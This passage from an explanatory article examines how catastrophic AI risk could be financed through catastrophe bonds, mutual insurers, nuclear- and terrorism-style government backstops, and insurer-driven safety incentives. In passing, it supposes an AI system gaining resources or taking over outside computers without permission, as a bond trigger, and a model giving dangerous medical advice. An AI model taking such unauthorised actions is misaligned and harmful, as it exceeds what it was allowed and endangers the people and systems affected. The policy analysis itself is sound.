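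*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) describes how this could work for AI. (Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk.) An AI developer sets up a separate company, which sells bonds to investors and keeps their money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly fee. If a defined AI disaster happens before the bond ends, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes towards the damage. Otherwise they get it back.

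Nobody can make a collateral call on such a bond, and a downgrade of the developer does not reduce the money available. The cover does depend on keeping the money in safe assets, which AIG did not do with the cash from its securities lending programme.

Full funding is expensive. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year. Investors would want that 2% plus another four to six times as much, because the risk is new and hard to model, so the yearly fee would be 10–14% of the amount covered. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could support $350–500 million of cover, at most a third of what Anthropic paid to settle one copyright case. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3–5 billion within years, but even $5 billion would cover only 5% of a $100 billion disaster.

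The hardest part is defining the disaster. Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger.

| What releases the money | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Follows the developer's actual liability | Victims and investors may wait years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining resources without permission | Fast | The event may not match the harm |
| AI losses across the industry pass a set level | No dispute over which developer was responsible | Careful developers share the cost of others' failures |

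Suppose a bond pays $500 million if an AI system takes over outside computers without permission. The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 might have released the whole amount regardless of the damage. But if a model gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, the developer could owe $2 billion and the bond would pay nothing. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers: an event would move the money into escrow, and a court would later decide whether to release it. This would protect victims if the developer went bankrupt, though they might still wait years to be paid.

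Investors would also lose money at a bad time, because a disaster large enough to trigger the bond would probably cause AI shares to fall. Investors who own those shares would want a higher fee. In that respect, an AI bond would resemble the top slice of a mortgage CDO more than a hurricane bond. Reti and Weil suggest that buyers could bet against technology shares to offset the risk, but whoever took the other side of that bet would bear the loss.

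### A mutual, and a ban on captives

Trout prefers a mutual, which is an insurer that its customers own. The leading AI developers would insure one another against catastrophes, and each would pay premiums based on how much risk it took.

Suppose five developers each put $2 billion into a mutual insurer. If one of them causes an $8 billion loss, the mutual pays, and each member loses $1.6 billion. Each member therefore has a strong reason to check how the others test their models before a loss occurs, and the expertise to do it. By contrast, AIGFP's customers had little reason to examine its other deals as long as AIG kept its credit rating.

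A separate mutual, like the bond insurers, could fail without endangering anyone's home or car insurance, but it could also have far too little capital, as they did.

Five members are too few to spread the risk. Trout accepts that pooling does little for catastrophes, and sees the benefit mainly in supervision. One terrible accident might also turn investors or governments against the whole industry, so all the members could get into trouble together. A mutual should therefore collect its capital in advance rather than rely on members' promises to contribute later. Trout also points out that although no single member would control the board, all the members would benefit from low premiums and lenient inspections.

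Trout says that if developers did not form a mutual, the government could require them to buy catastrophe cover and make insurers provide it through a joint company. In the nuclear industry, a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers some risks, and a joint company, American Nuclear Insurers, covers others.

Trout would also stop developers from meeting such a requirement with a pure captive, which covers only its parent. Suppose a developer has $10 billion and moves $2 billion into a captive. If the developer then causes $15 billion of damage, victims can still get at most $10 billion. No outsider bears any of the risk or has a reason to inspect the models. AIG's guarantee of AIGFP had a similar weakness, because AIG also had to support the securities lending programme.

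A ban on uninsured work could backfire if nobody sold the required cover. Developers would then have to stop work or ignore the law, and small ones would suffer first. The ban makes sense only alongside a working mutual or joint company.

### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the cost of a nuclear accident into layers. These are the current amounts, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal nuclear safety regulator.

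| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers, under a policy for each reactor site | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $0.75 billion |
| Beyond that | Congress decides whether to help | No set amount |

The first three layers provide a little over $16 billion. Owners pay towards the second layer only after an accident, an arrangement the Congressional Research Service (2025) describes as industry self-insurance. In return, the law limits their liability.

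American Nuclear Insurers charges an average of about $1.1 million a year for the first layer of cover at a site with one reactor, or 0.22% of the $500 million limit. At Reti and Weil's prices, a $500 million AI bond would cost $50–70 million a year. The nuclear cover is cheaper partly because insurers have decades of experience with reactors, and partly because they can use the same capital to back many policies, while a bond ties up the full amount for a single risk.

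The second layer is an unfunded promise, like AIGFP's, but it is more believable because it divides the cost among 95 reactors, most of which should still be earning money after an accident at one of them. Five AI developers would have to promise $3 billion each to provide the same $15 billion. One of them would have caused the disaster, and the others might be losing customers because of it.

### How it insures terrorism

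Price-Anderson provides money for the people an accident harms, while the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), the 2002 law behind the data call, protects the insurers. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, and in return the government shares their largest losses.

The programme applies if the Treasury secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and insured losses pass $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible based on its premiums. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the government then pays 80% of the claims above that and the insurer pays 20%. The government charges no premium in advance, but if the industry's total losses stay below a set level, the Treasury has to recover some or all of its money through surcharges on later policies. The law caps the programme at $100 billion of insured losses a year, less than half the cost of the modelled nuclear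 attack.

The government has never had to pay. But the law is temporary, and it lapsed for 12 days in 2015 before Congress renewed it. The renewal gradually raised the threshold for government help from $100 million to $200 million and cut the government's share from 85% to 80%, so insurers now bear more of the risk.

The current law expires on 31 December 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 on 29 June 2026 to extend it (Hemenway 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 on 28 September, without opposition (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). At the end of September, Congress still had to agree on one version because the two bills set different thresholds (Rosanes 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

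### One AI disaster, layer by layer

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop like Price-Anderson for AI losses that private insurers cannot absorb. Suppose Congress created one for five AI developers, each with $500 million of private insurance and a $500 million catastrophe bond. If one developer's faulty model caused a disaster, its insurance and bond would cover the first $1 billion of losses. The five developers would share up to $15 billion of further losses equally, and the government would pay up to $50 billion more.

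| Who pays | $5 billion disaster | $40 billion disaster | $200 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Bond investors | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| All five developers | $4 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Government | $0 | $24 billion | $50 billion |
| Nobody, so victims bear it | $0 | $0 | $134 billion |

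The private layers cover all the losses from the smallest disaster. The government already pays 60% of the losses from the $40 billion disaster. If that disaster also bankrupted the responsible developer and one of its rivals, the other three developers would pay only $9 billion, and Congress would need to have decided in advance who would cover the missing $6 billion.

Insurers would also face claims from their ordinary business customers in the same disaster, and a government backstop like TRIA could protect them. In the earlier stress scenario, $4 billion of AI claims and a $1 billion investment loss used up all of the insurer's capital. With a $1 billion deductible, the government would pay 80% of the other $3 billion in claims, or $2.4 billion. The insurer would pay the remaining $1.6 billion and, after the investment loss, have $2.4 billion of capital left. Even if all 800 exposed customers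 claimed in full, it would have $1.6 billion left.

### Does a promised rescue encourage risk-taking?

An insurer with a backstop can sell more policies. If its deductible stayed at $1 billion, the insurer above could sell four times as many before the same stress used up its capital. TRIA limits this by tying the deductible to premiums. If the deductible grew in line with sales, the insurer could sell only two and a half times as many. Congress may want insurers to sell more, since the backstop is meant to make cover available, but the government would take on much of the extra risk.

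AI developers may also take less care if they expect the government to pay. They may expect a rescue even if the government promises nothing. AIG's creditors had no government guarantee, yet the rescue paid them in full. Carpenter and colleagues list avoiding improvised bailouts as a benefit of the terrorism programme. If the government promises cover in advance, it can require safety inspections and exposure limits, and charge for the risk, before it owes anything.

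This argument is strongest for losses that a government would almost certainly cover anyway. For smaller losses, the promise may protect companies that the government would otherwise have let fail.

It also assumes that the government charges a sensible price, and neither American scheme does. TRIA, the terrorism programme, collects nothing in advance, and reactor owners pay nothing for the possibility that Congress will help them. TRIA has paid no claims so far, and a trade association for insurers says it has worked "at no cost to the taxpayer", but AIGFP's mortgage swaps had also gone years without a claim.

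An AI backstop would also be difficult to price. The expected cost of a disaster that used up the whole $50 billion would be $50 million a year if the annual chance was 1 in 1,000, and $500 million if it was 1 in 100. Even a crude charge would be better than none, especially if it rose with the scale of a developer's operations.

The government would also have to define what it was covering. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that insurers have asked for a government backstop for cyberattacks, but that it was never clear which attacks the government would regard as catastrophic or what it would want in return.

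### Would insurers make AI safer?

All these arrangements would work better if insurers also made disasters less likely, but moral hazard can have the opposite effect.

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can still reduce harm overall when companies already have little reason to be careful. AI developers are racing for market share, and their rivals benefit from any safety research they pay for. A developer would also go bankrupt before it could pay for a catastrophe in full, so it can ignore part of the cost. An insurer that had to pay would care about losses that the developer could ignore.

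Trout doesn't expect this to happen without government action. Trout thinks the law should require a lot of cover for catastrophes only, from a specialised insurer or mutual, and that a broad requirement to buy a little cover for everything would do little good. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but did the research before joining and without the company's funding.

Schwarcz and Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity, are sceptical because governments once had similar hopes for cyber insurance. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the market grow, expecting that insurers would identify the best security measures and reward customers who adopted them. Most insurers instead set prices by a customer's revenue and industry, and relied on questionnaires that could not show whether the customer had set up its security properly. A surge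 in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took them by surprise.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to charge a developer that spends more on safety the same premium as a careless one, because AI systems change quickly and are hard to assess. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have the government require audits, tests and incident reports.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved and now insist on measures such as multi-factor authentication. Trout also argues that even crude premiums would discourage developers from expanding recklessly, because premiums rise as a company does more business. That is a reasonable point about how much AI a developer deploys, but the objection was about how carefully the developer deploys it.

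Nuclear power is Trout's main example of success. Insurers inspect American plants, rate their safety and model the risks, and serious safety incidents at the plants have fallen by more than 90%. But a strict federal regulator also oversees the plants, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to insurers.

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of insurance. Suppose an inspection costs $2 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a full claim by 0.1 percentage points. On a $10 billion policy for an AI developer, the inspection would reduce expected claims by $10 million a year. On a $10 million cyber policy, it would reduce them by $10,000. Cyber insurers have many customers with small limits, so detailed inspections rarely pay for themselves. A mutual with five members and very high limits would have much better reason to inspect its members.

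The cyber record is therefore good evidence about the AI policies insurers sell now, but weaker evidence about the arrangement Trout proposes, which nobody has tried for AI. Both sides also want more disclosure. Trout acknowledges that cyber insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who kept an investigation's findings from the customer so that the findings could not become evidence of negligence. This reduces the insurer's costs but makes the next attack more likely to succeed.

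### Losses that nobody can insure

An insurer's interest in safety also stops at its policy limit. If it can lose at most $10 billion, it has no more financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster than a $10 billion one. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about developers. If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to prevent even greater harm.

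At $10 million per death, the damages in that example would come to $10 trillion, more than 600 times what Price-Anderson provides for a nuclear accident. Raising an insurer's capital from $5 billion to $50 billion would make almost no difference. A government could borrow some of the $10 trillion and spread the cost over decades, but only if it still functioned and people still lent to it.

Noema proposes punitive damages, which courts can award on top of compensation. If a developer caused a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court could make it pay for the risk it had taken, but this works only if a smaller accident happens first.

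The most extreme disasters could destroy the insurer, the government behind it and the people entitled to compensation. No capital rule, bond or backstop can compensate anyone for such a loss, so only safeguards that prevent it are useful.
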